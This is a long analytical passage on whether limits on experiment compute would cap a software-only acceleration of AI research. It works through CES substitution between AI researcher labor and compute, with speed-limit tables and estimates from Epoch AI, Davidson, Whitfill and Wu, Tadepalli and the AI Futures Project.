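Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researchers follows a method from Epoch AI, whose own 2025 estimate had a median of 7 million and a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, 44% of its compute at the time. It estimated the chips' output both from their speed and from the number of ChatGPT messages, and settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day.

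Epoch AI then estimated in two ways how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would mean 80 million workers. On software tasks that METR had timed with human programmers, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for eight hours of human work, which would mean 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get its estimate of 7 million workers. Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens falls between the two approaches' token counts.

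Both estimates use all the compute that OpenAI had for running models, which would leave none for customers. Both also assume that an AI researcher gets as much done in a day as a human one. That isn't true yet. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, up from 13% in March. Phil Trammell, in a report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argues that progress may be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and combine the results.

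OpenAI's spending suggests that Chan and colleagues' central figure of 20 million researchers is too high. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $30 per million tokens written, the 500,000 tokens assumed for a researcher's workday cost $15. Dividing the median OpenAI researcher's $600 of inference a day in mid-August by the 3.1 agent-workdays used for each human workday gives about $200 per agent-workday. Part of the difference is probably reading, since an agent rereads files and its own history at every step, and the $15 covers only what it writes. If the higher cost reflects more chip time, the same chips would run about 1.5 million researchers. This is a rough check, because an agent-workday measures running time and not human-equivalent output. Even 1.5 million would be hundreds of times any developer's research staff.

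### What thinking takes from experiments

With a fixed amount of R&D compute, every chip that runs an AI researcher is one fewer for testing ideas. Epoch AI's median works out at about 15 AI researchers per H100-equivalent. Applied to the 870,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had for R&D at the end of 2025, it gives:

| Part of R&D compute running AI researchers | AI researchers | H100-equivalents left for experiments and final runs | Left per AI researcher |
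|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130,000 | 861,000 | 6.6 chips |
| 10% | 1.3 million | 783,000 | 14 hours a day on one chip |
| 50% | 6.5 million | 435,000 | 1.6 hours a day on one chip |
| 90% | 11.7 million | 87,000 | 11 minutes a day on one chip |

Using 1% of the compute for experiments to run AI researchers instead would add far more researchers than OpenAI employs. Even if each one needed ten times as many chips as Epoch AI's median implies, 1% would still run 13,000 of them. But a developer with 2,000 human researchers and no AI ones would have 435 chips per person for experiments. If it used 10% of that compute to run AI researchers, each of them would have a little over half a chip. Most would have to work by reading, reasoning and running small tests, because a single experiment on thousands of chips would use up the allowance of thousands of researchers.

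More chips wouldn't change this ratio. If a fraction x of R&D compute runs AI researchers and each chip runs n of them, then the number of chips left per researcher is

$$\frac{1-x}{n\,x}$$

The amount of experiment compute per AI researcher doesn't depend on the developer's size. A leader with twice the chips could run twice as many researchers, each with the same experiment compute as before. If each researcher needs less compute for inference, the leader can run more of them, but each gets less experiment compute.

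When asked how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 30%, far more than the few percent that the agents were probably using. But the question compared having agents with having none, so the answer doesn't show whether an additional chip would do more good running an agent or an experiment. OpenAI cautions that the availability of compute, and not only the ability of its agents, may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

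## How thinking and experiments combine in AI research

Whether an extra chip is more useful running an AI researcher or an experiment depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists model this kind of substitution with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which gives the output that two inputs produce together. Here the inputs are experiment compute, K, and cognitive labor, L, which is the thinking that people or AI systems do. The output is research effort, F. With each input measured as a multiple of today's amount, F is a weighted average of K^ρ and L^ρ, raised to the power 1/ρ.

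$$F = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The weight α measures how much compute matters at today's mix of inputs. If α is 0.5, adding 1% to either compute or labor raises research effort by about half a percent.

The power ρ sets how easily labor and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, and enough labor could replace compute entirely. At ρ = −1 it describes a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. Thinking a hundred times faster doesn't shorten the waiting, so the project still takes just over half its original time.

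The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses the same thing on a different scale:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

A ρ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5, and a ρ of 0 corresponds to a σ of 1. Thinking and experiments are complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1) and substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1).

### The speed limit

Hold compute at today's level (K = 1) and let labor grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the labor term drops out of the formula and leaves

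$$F_{\max} = \left[\alpha\right]^{1/\rho} = \alpha^{1/\rho}$$

Tom Davidson uses this result in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He treats research effort as the pace of software progress, so F_max is the fastest pace, relative to today's, that any number of AI researchers of any ability could reach. The table gives that limit for α = 0.5, along with the pace at smaller amounts of labor.

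| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3x | 3.8x | 4x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 18x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | none |

Ten times the labor makes research only 1.8x to 3.2x as fast, depending on ρ, even though the limits with unlimited labor range from 2x to infinity. The speed-ups developers have reported so far are therefore weak evidence about ρ. One exception is METR's estimate of about 1.9x at Anthropic, which would leave almost no room for further speed-up if ρ were −1.

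The limit is also sensitive to α, the weight on compute. With ρ at −0.4, the limit is 20x if α is 0.3 and 2.4x if α is 0.7. Davidson chose 0.5 because developers pay very high salaries for the best researchers, while those researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that neither researchers nor compute is the only constraint. This argument is reasonable but only loosely supports 0.5, and an error in α can matter as much as an error in ρ.

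The limit is α^(1/ρ) × K, where K is experiment compute, so doubling K doubles the limit. A bigger share of the world's chips would therefore still help a leader that had all the AI researchers it could use.

### When progress accelerates by itself

A speed limit doesn't settle whether progress feeds on itself. For that, Whitfill and Wu add an equation for how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, rises:

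$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

Here θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get harder to find. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more effort than the one before, and if it is above 1, each takes less. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work when many work at once. If λ were 0.5, 32 times the research effort would make progress only 5.7 times as fast.

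Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can fully replace a human researcher. Total labor becomes

$$L = H + \frac{A\,K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and c is how much of it one AI researcher needs. Better algorithms raise L because the same chips can run more researchers. With everything but A held fixed, they work out when the growth of A keeps accelerating, which is software-only acceleration in its strongest form.

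| σ | Condition for software-only acceleration |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−α)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can't push research effort past the speed limit. Growth could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1, meaning ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. But in that case a fixed team of humans would also produce runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

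When σ is exactly 1, research effort has no ceiling, but it grows more slowly than labor because compute stays fixed. Labor rises in proportion to A, so effort rises as A to the power 1−α, and progress accelerates only if this growth outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. When σ is above 1, labor can fully replace compute, so the exponent 1−α drops out and acceleration becomes easier.

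Both conditions are thresholds on the returns to research effort, r = λ/(1−φ), the percentage rise in A from a 1% rise in cumulative effort. Acceleration requires r above 1 when σ is above 1, and r above 2 when σ is 1 and α is 0.5.

The conditions are for growth that never stops accelerating, and a developer could make a lot of progress without meeting them. With σ at 0.87, the speed limit is about 100x. If a leader reached half of that for a few months, the eventual fall in its growth rate would matter little to it.

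### The case for a tight limit

The argument that compute would stop software-only acceleration early comes mainly from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It argues that research needs both insight and data from experiments, and that the two are probably complements. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval (2014) had estimated as the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI wrote that with this value, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

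Epoch AI doesn't show the calculation, and Davidson says he isn't sure where the figure comes from. Whitfill and Wu's equation gives one way to get it. An elasticity of 0.7 is a ρ of about −0.43, so with equal weights the speed limit is 5x. Suppose unlimited AI researchers arrive overnight and the leader's research effort jumps to that limit. Its growth rate is five times today's at first, then falls as ideas get harder to find, and it is back to today's rate once A has risen by a factor of

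$$\left(\alpha^{1/\rho}\right)^{r}$$

If r, the returns to research, is 1, that factor is 5, which is less than tenfold. If efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, the leader would get its fivefold improvement in about five months instead of ten. If r is 2, the factor would be 25, so whether it stays below ten depends on r as well as σ.

Epoch AI offers two other pieces of evidence. First, among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around 3 to 4x a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI concedes that this pattern can't show they are complements to thinking. Second, programmers have been automating parts of research for decades, most recently with AI coding tools, yet science hasn't sped up dramatically. This second piece of evidence is weaker now because Epoch AI wrote before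 the past year's large gains in AI coding. Epoch AI calls all of this evidence low in quality and says it can't rule out a σ of 1 or more, but it still thinks people should treat a software-only acceleration as unlikely by default.

A better reason to expect a tight limit is specific to AI. An improvement that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need to test ideas at something close to the size of the models they mean to build. Whitfill and Wu count the number of such frontier experiments that a developer can run as

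$$E = x\,\frac{K}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

where K_train is the compute for a final training run. The multiplier x reflects how small an experiment can be and still be informative. If experiments a thousandth of the size of the final run give reliable answers, x is 1,000.

In 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its R&D compute as on final training runs, enough for about nine repeats of those runs or 900 experiments at 1% of their size. If a developer gets ten times the compute but also makes its final runs ten times bigger, it can run no more frontier experiments than before. Better algorithms don't raise that number either, because they make the experiments and the final run more productive by the same factor, so A cancels out of the fraction. If E belongs in the formula in place of K, and E is a complement to thinking, software-only acceleration runs into the speed limit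 even while algorithms improve quickly.

### Ways around the limit

Davidson thinks that estimates from factories are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, while automated research would change it by many factors of ten, and nobody has tested whether the formula holds over such a range. Studies over longer periods also find higher values of σ. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent production methods that suit whatever input they have plenty of. Davidson adds that this took people years or decades, whereas fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

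That supposes there are undiscovered ways of doing AI research with very few experiments. Davidson argues that they must exist in principle, and tentatively credits the argument to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Infinitely many AI researchers could do all the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so the experiment itself would need no chips. Davidson admits that this isn't feasible. The argument is also weaker than it seems, because the AI researchers run on chips too, and would use vastly more compute on the arithmetic than the experiment would have.

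**Smarter researchers.** A more practical reply is that factory estimates measure the effect of more workers, while automated researchers would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight human AI researchers. Their median guess was that raising every researcher from the level of the median employee to that of the top one would make AI progress six times as fast.

A commenter on the forum copy of the note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, took this further by imagining a company with all of OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, the best of whom is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guessed that it would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if the gains from better thinking ran out at exactly the level of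 today's human researchers, so a company with much better researchers should also progress much faster than OpenAI.

Davidson suggested a reply for the sceptics. The aliens would never ask for more chips, because they couldn't write code fast enough to use the ones they had. Real researchers do ask for more, so thinking may already have stopped being the scarce input. He still considers the alien example probably the strongest argument against the frontier-experiments view, since it seems implausible that the aliens would have no use for extra compute.

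I don't think either side's examples can settle this, because a smarter workforce is already a larger L in the formula, and the speed limit applies even when L is unlimited. Smarter researchers can exceed the limit only if their intelligence lets them learn more from each experiment.

Better thinking could reduce the compute that AI research needs, because a good researcher chooses better experiments and stops bad ones early, but it is unknown by how much.

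Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When a leader's algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Progress then multiplies both thinking and experiments, and doubling both doubles research effort. If this is right, progress accelerates when φ + λ > 1, or equivalently r > 1, whatever σ is, so it hardly matters whether thinking and experiments are complements.

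The sceptic's answer is the frontier experiment, where A cancels out. Davidson responds that if this objection were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. He weakened this point himself in the forum discussion by noting that labor also grew over that decade, by perhaps a factor of 100, or 10 after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. With ten times the labor and a ρ of −0.4, compute would have become scarcer without becoming the only thing that mattered, which he thought roughly realistic. By the formula, an extra 1% of labor would then add about 0.28% to research effort, down from 0.5%. The past decade is therefore about as consistent with a fairly tight limit as with a loose one.

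A leader could also stop making its models bigger for a while. Each gain in efficiency would then reduce the compute it needs for a model of the same ability, so it could run more experiments at that level. But this would delay better models, which is a disadvantage if its rivals keep scaling up.

Extrapolating from small runs would raise x in the frontier-experiments formula. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant x doesn't change the conditions for acceleration, so small experiments help only if AI researchers keep getting better at learning from them. Davidson expects developers to get by with experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. He accepts that there may be a floor, since researchers might learn nothing from an experiment with a billionth of a frontier run's compute, but he doubts the floor would matter before progress was ten times as fast. Researchers also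 need some large runs to find out which small-scale results carry over, and the result of Anthropic's automated safety research didn't carry over cleanly.

Davidson's last reply is that AI research has several routes to progress and needs only one of them to work. Developers might extrapolate from small runs, design better experiments, improve the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, or use a model's own output as training data for the next. They would choose whichever route needed the least compute, so the limit applies only if compute constrains every route. Compute might still constrain them all, since generating training data requires running models on chips, and the routes that need the least compute could run out soonest because everyone uses them first.

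Progress could also depend on how many experiments a developer can run one after another. If each experiment has to wait for the result of the last and can only run so fast, neither more thinking nor more chips would help beyond some point. Davidson raised this possibility himself but doubts that it is severe, because no other science has reached a point where more research effort was useless.

A commenter in the forum discussion also questioned the formula itself. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human labor by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labor should by now be very scarce, and adding more of it should speed up progress enormously. Another commenter replied that compute has become far cheaper while wages have risen, so developers would have bought much more compute per researcher unless the two were perfect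 complements. The growth figures therefore have to be compared with the change in prices to show how easily one replaces the other. Davidson still found the original point compelling, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2 for the version of the formula that uses plain compute.

His overall guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the speed limit at 32x or higher. He adds that the exact value within that range matters little early on, when labor has grown 10- to 1,000-fold. But it seems to matter at the upper end of that growth, since in the table a thousand times the labor gives a 10x speedup at ρ = −0.2 and 32x at ρ = 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

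### AI researchers run on chips too

The formula treats labor and compute as separate inputs, but a leader has to divide the same chips between AI researchers and experiments, and the best division depends on σ. Suppose that putting all of its R&D compute into AI researchers would supply m times today's labor, that human labor is negligible by comparison, and that α is 0.5. The fraction of chips, x, that it should use for AI researchers then satisfies

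$$\frac{x}{1-x} = m^{\,\sigma-1}$$

Here x is a share of chips, as in the previous section, not the extrapolation multiplier. If m is 1,000, the best share for thinking is 50% when σ is 1, 24% when ρ is −0.2 and 12% when ρ is −0.4. When thinking and experiments are complements, better algorithms raise m and lower the best share, so a leader whose AI researchers come to need very little compute to run should use most of its chips for experiments.

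In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI studies the labor side of this more closely. He objects that the usual models treat the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks. Humans can do all of them, AI can do only some, and too little work on one task limits the value of work on the others. He holds both the number of human researchers and the compute for running AI researchers fixed.

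AI can improve in two ways in this model. Greater capability means that it can do a larger share of the tasks, and greater efficiency means that each chip gets more done on the tasks it can already do. If L is the human workforce, X the AI labor that the chips supply, and a the share of tasks that AI can do, research capacity can't exceed either of

$$L + X \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{L}{(1-a)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

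In these expressions, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. When AI can do half the tasks, the tasks left to humans cap research at about six times what humans alone could do. When AI can do 90% of tasks, the cap rises to about 370 times. But if the chips supply only nine times as much labor as the human workforce, research still can't exceed ten times the human level.

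Acceleration therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both the supply of AI labor and the cap that human-only tasks impose. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread too thin across a growing number of tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that a doubling of effort now yields about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He bases this on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while the research workforce of leading developers grew about 2.4-fold. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete and gets 3.45 doublings of the human-task cap, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, though he warns against reading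 that figure as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

As Tadepalli stresses, this model leaves out experiment compute, so the 49% applies to the case where experiments never run short. Adding experiments as another complement could only lower the figure. The model also leaves out factors that would raise it, including full automation and AI that chooses research directions better than any human.

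Neither of his conditions includes the number of chips. A leader with twice the inference compute starts with twice as many AI researchers and makes faster progress from the beginning, but whether that progress accelerates depends on how much each round of research improves efficiency and capability.

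## What the estimates of substitution between labor and compute show

Tadepalli notes that experiments could be a strong complement to research labor. Whitfill and Wu made the main attempt to measure how strong, using data from four AI developers. One version of their model gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, and another gave −0.10. The first would mean that research labor easily replaces compute, and the second that it can't replace experiments at all.

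### How Whitfill and Wu estimated σ

Chips have become much cheaper per calculation, while researchers' pay hasn't fallen. A developer that wants the most research for its money should therefore use more compute per researcher, and how much more depends on how easily compute replaces researchers. Write K for experiment compute, H for the number of staff, w for the wage and r for the price of compute. Minimising the cost of a given amount of research under the CES formula gives

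$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + \sigma\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a developer uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee when σ is 0.5, and six times as much when σ is 2.58. A regression can therefore estimate σ as the slope of a line through the data. The regression gives each developer its own baseline and assumes that AI did no research work before 2025.

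Each observation is one developer in one year. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Those spans add up to 25 observations, but the regression tables list 27.

Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include everyone on the payroll. This isn't a problem if researchers stayed a constant fraction of staff, but that is doubtful for OpenAI after it built a consumer business around ChatGPT. Pay data are good for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, because their financial statements give total staff costs. Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job adverts, news reports and salary websites. They used cloud rental rates for the price of compute, guessing which chips each developer had in each year.

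The compute quantities are the weakest part of the estimates. Whitfill and Wu add up training compute by developer and year from Epoch AI's list of notable models, and reuse the previous year's figure when a developer released no major model. They had almost no data on experiment compute except a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, so they set experiment compute to a third of training compute for every developer in every year.

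The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or change | Compute version | Frontier-experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards (16 observations) | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 (23 observations) | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
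| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The instrument row uses only the part of each developer's wage that local pay for skilled workers predicts. This guards against bias from a hidden factor, such as better research tools, that raises both pay and compute use.

The standard errors in the table don't account for errors in the underlying data. When Whitfill and Wu simulated such errors, the full-sample standard errors rose to 0.66 for the compute version and 0.42 for the other. The 95% interval is then about 1.3 to 3.9 for the compute version. For the other version it reaches about 0.7, the manufacturing figure that Epoch AI borrowed. σ can't be negative in the model, so Whitfill and Wu treat the other version's estimate of −0.10 as zero. At σ = 0, the speed limit is 1x, so no amount of extra thinking would speed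 up research.

### Why model size reverses the answer

The compute version assumes a chip-hour is equally useful whatever the size of the models a developer is building. Developers responded to cheaper compute by using far more of it per employee, which is how buyers behave when one input can easily replace another.

The other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of chip-hours. The price of one such experiment is the price of compute times the amount it needs. Training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so this price rose, and it rose faster than wages. Developers still shifted their spending from staff towards compute, so staff were probably not a good replacement for these experiments. The same shift in spending therefore suggests that labor and compute are substitutes if chip-hours are the right measure of compute, and complements if near-frontier experiments are.

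In the regression, the change amounts to adding training compute as a control:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln K_{\text{train}}$$

Because K is always a third of K_train in the data, the number of frontier experiments is the same for every developer in every year. Holding training compute constant therefore also holds experiment compute constant, and only headcount can vary on the left-hand side. The −0.10 measures how headcount moved with relative wages at a given amount of training compute. When wages doubled relative to compute prices, headcount was about 7% higher. That is very little evidence about whether people can replace experiments. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

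Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. If the ratio were off by the same factor throughout, the error would be harmless because it would only shift the baseline. But by Epoch AI's figures, everything other than final runs cost OpenAI about nine times as much as final runs in 2024, and cost two Chinese developers three to seven times as much. If the ratio differs that much between companies, it has probably changed within them too.

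### Criticisms and replies

A commenter on an earlier version of Whitfill and Wu's paper, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that its compute figures were far too low. They implied that OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations for research over 2023 and 2024, which would cost around $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The reply was that the estimate of σ is still correct as long as the size of the error is unrelated to wages and compute prices, though the gap should make everyone less confident in the estimates.

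A second commenter doubted that developers minimise costs in the way the method requires. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5 times, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18 times. A cost-minimising Anthropic would then spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute, but he thought it spent about a quarter as much, a ninefold mismatch. The reply cited OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which would shrink the mismatch to about 3.5-fold. The authors conceded that hiring quickly is costly and that big buyers of chips get discounts, either of which could bias the estimate of σ.

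Another commenter raised the effect of better algorithms on the cost of experiments. The authors agreed that they had understated how fast compute was getting cheaper. They re-estimated the compute version, assuming that A doubled every eight months, and got 0.89 (last row of the table). They describe all their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 makes labor and compute complements. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a speed limit of about 325x. The limit is 14x if the elasticity is one standard error lower, and there is practically no limit if it is one standard error higher.

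Their correction may be only half complete. It seems to apply A to the price of compute but not to the quantity. If better algorithms get more out of each chip, developers also had more effective compute per employee than the raw figures show, and the equation should be

$$\ln\frac{AK}{H} = \sigma\ln\frac{Aw}{r} + \text{constant}$$

If the data followed smooth trends, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 would together imply that compute per employee grew about fourfold a year and relative wages about 1.7-fold. Multiplying both growth factors by the assumed 2.8-fold annual growth in A gives a σ of about 1.5, which would again make thinking and compute substitutes. The data aren't smooth, so this check is rough, but it suggests that the 0.89 estimate is weak evidence that they are complements.

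In the forum version, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the frontier-experiments estimate if they had to pick, because adding training compute as a control shouldn't have changed σ if the compute version were right. They acknowledged that this reasoning was far from conclusive, since adding a control can make the bias worse if both versions are wrong. Their paper takes no side and notes that the compute version has better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

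METR's later 1.9x estimate for Anthropic counts against a σ near zero, because with equal weights it requires a σ of at least about 0.48.

### The AI Futures Project's parameters

Forecasters who need a value for ρ have had to rely partly on judgment. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how quickly AI will automate AI research and what happens afterwards. It combines coding labor and experiment compute using the CES formula, with a median ρ of −0.155, or a σ of 0.87. It also gives each input diminishing returns by raising coding labor to the power 0.5 and experiment compute to the power 0.65, so a thousand times the coding labor counts as 32 times, and ten times the experiment compute counts as 4.5 times.

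These values come from estimates of how fast research would go in hypothetical situations, such as having a tenth of the experiment compute or unlimited coding labor. With unlimited coding labor, the forecasters' 90% interval is that research would go between 2 and 201 times as fast. They say they based only some of the model's parameters on data and guessed the rest by intuition.

With equal weights on the two inputs, a ρ of −0.155 gives a speed limit of about 88x. The midpoint of the forecasters' interval on a logarithmic scale is lower, about 20x, which corresponds to a weight on compute of about 0.63. Research would also approach the limit very slowly. With that weight and the diminishing returns, a thousand times the coding labor would make experiments go only about three times as fast. Because of diminishing returns to compute, a leader that doubled its experiment compute would raise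 its limit by 57% instead of 100%.

These limits apply only to coding. The model treats research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) as a separate multiplier, and assumes that the best of a thousand researchers has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. AI can go beyond the human range, so total research effort can grow far past 88x without more chips. The AI Futures Project expects taste to drive most of any software-only acceleration, and better coding to matter less as experiment compute runs short. With one forecaster's settings, better taste alone leads to runaway progress in 38% of simulations.

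The evidence on research taste is thin. A survey with 12 respondents suggested that taste rises fairly steadily within the human range. Extending that pattern to an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would give it about 50 times the median taste, but nobody knows whether that is realistic. On the other hand, the model may understate progress because it leaves out the possibility that a developer with a huge AI workforce would switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

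### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Whether the formula should count chip-hours or frontier experiments depends on whether small experiments reveal what works in large models. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where those gains came from.

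They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, they saved a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

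They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, it was about 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which also matters more in bigger runs, multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

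According to Cunningham and colleagues, this work puts algorithmic progress at 1.5x a year for small training runs and 2.5x a year at the frontier. Efficiency doubles about every 20 months at the first rate and about every 9 months at the second.

A developer needs large experiments to find algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes an algorithm that reduces compute by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. A researcher who could run only the small test would see a modest gain and might drop the idea. Gundlach and colleagues add that a new algorithm could even do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale, so limits on compute would slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use.

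This supports the frontier-experiments version. It also makes the historical rate of progress a poor guide to what a leader could do with a fixed stock of chips, because the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year over the same period, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from larger runs getting more out of existing ideas.

The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from runs on tiny models to budgets of around 10²² operations, so a small error in either slope would change it a lot. The researchers also can't rule out that better-tuned LSTMs would have kept up. Their study stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning took up much of developers' compute. Most of the scale dependence comes from one event, the replacement of the LSTM, which may not be typical of what AI researchers would find next.

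Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to build ever larger models. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do. Progress might slow while research changed direction, then pick up again. No leading developer has had to work that way for long, so this can't be tested against the historical record.

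### A model with compute as the only input

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, November 2025) gives compute the most weight by leaving labor out altogether. It uses the previous section's equation for the growth of A, with experiment compute in place of research effort. Under steady growth, A then grows r times as fast as experiment compute, where r is the returns to research. The paper forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, so if the growth of compute halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028, the paper forecasts that AI that completes month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability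 the delay is seven years.

Two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, provide a test of the link between training compute and ability. Each family includes models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with training compute along nearly the same slope in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. This comparison does not test the assumption that labor adds nothing to algorithmic progress.

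An appendix adds human labor back, with a weight of 0.67 and a σ of 1. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year and compute also trains the models directly. But under the same formula, a thousandfold increase in AI labor would make research effort about 100 times as large (1,000^0.67) on the same chips.

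Both versions fit the past almost equally well because compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew at steady rates, so either compute or staff could explain the gains in efficiency. Separating their effects requires a period when one grew much faster than the other. The growth of AI labor in 2026 may provide one, and METR's estimate for Anthropic already counts against leaving labor out.

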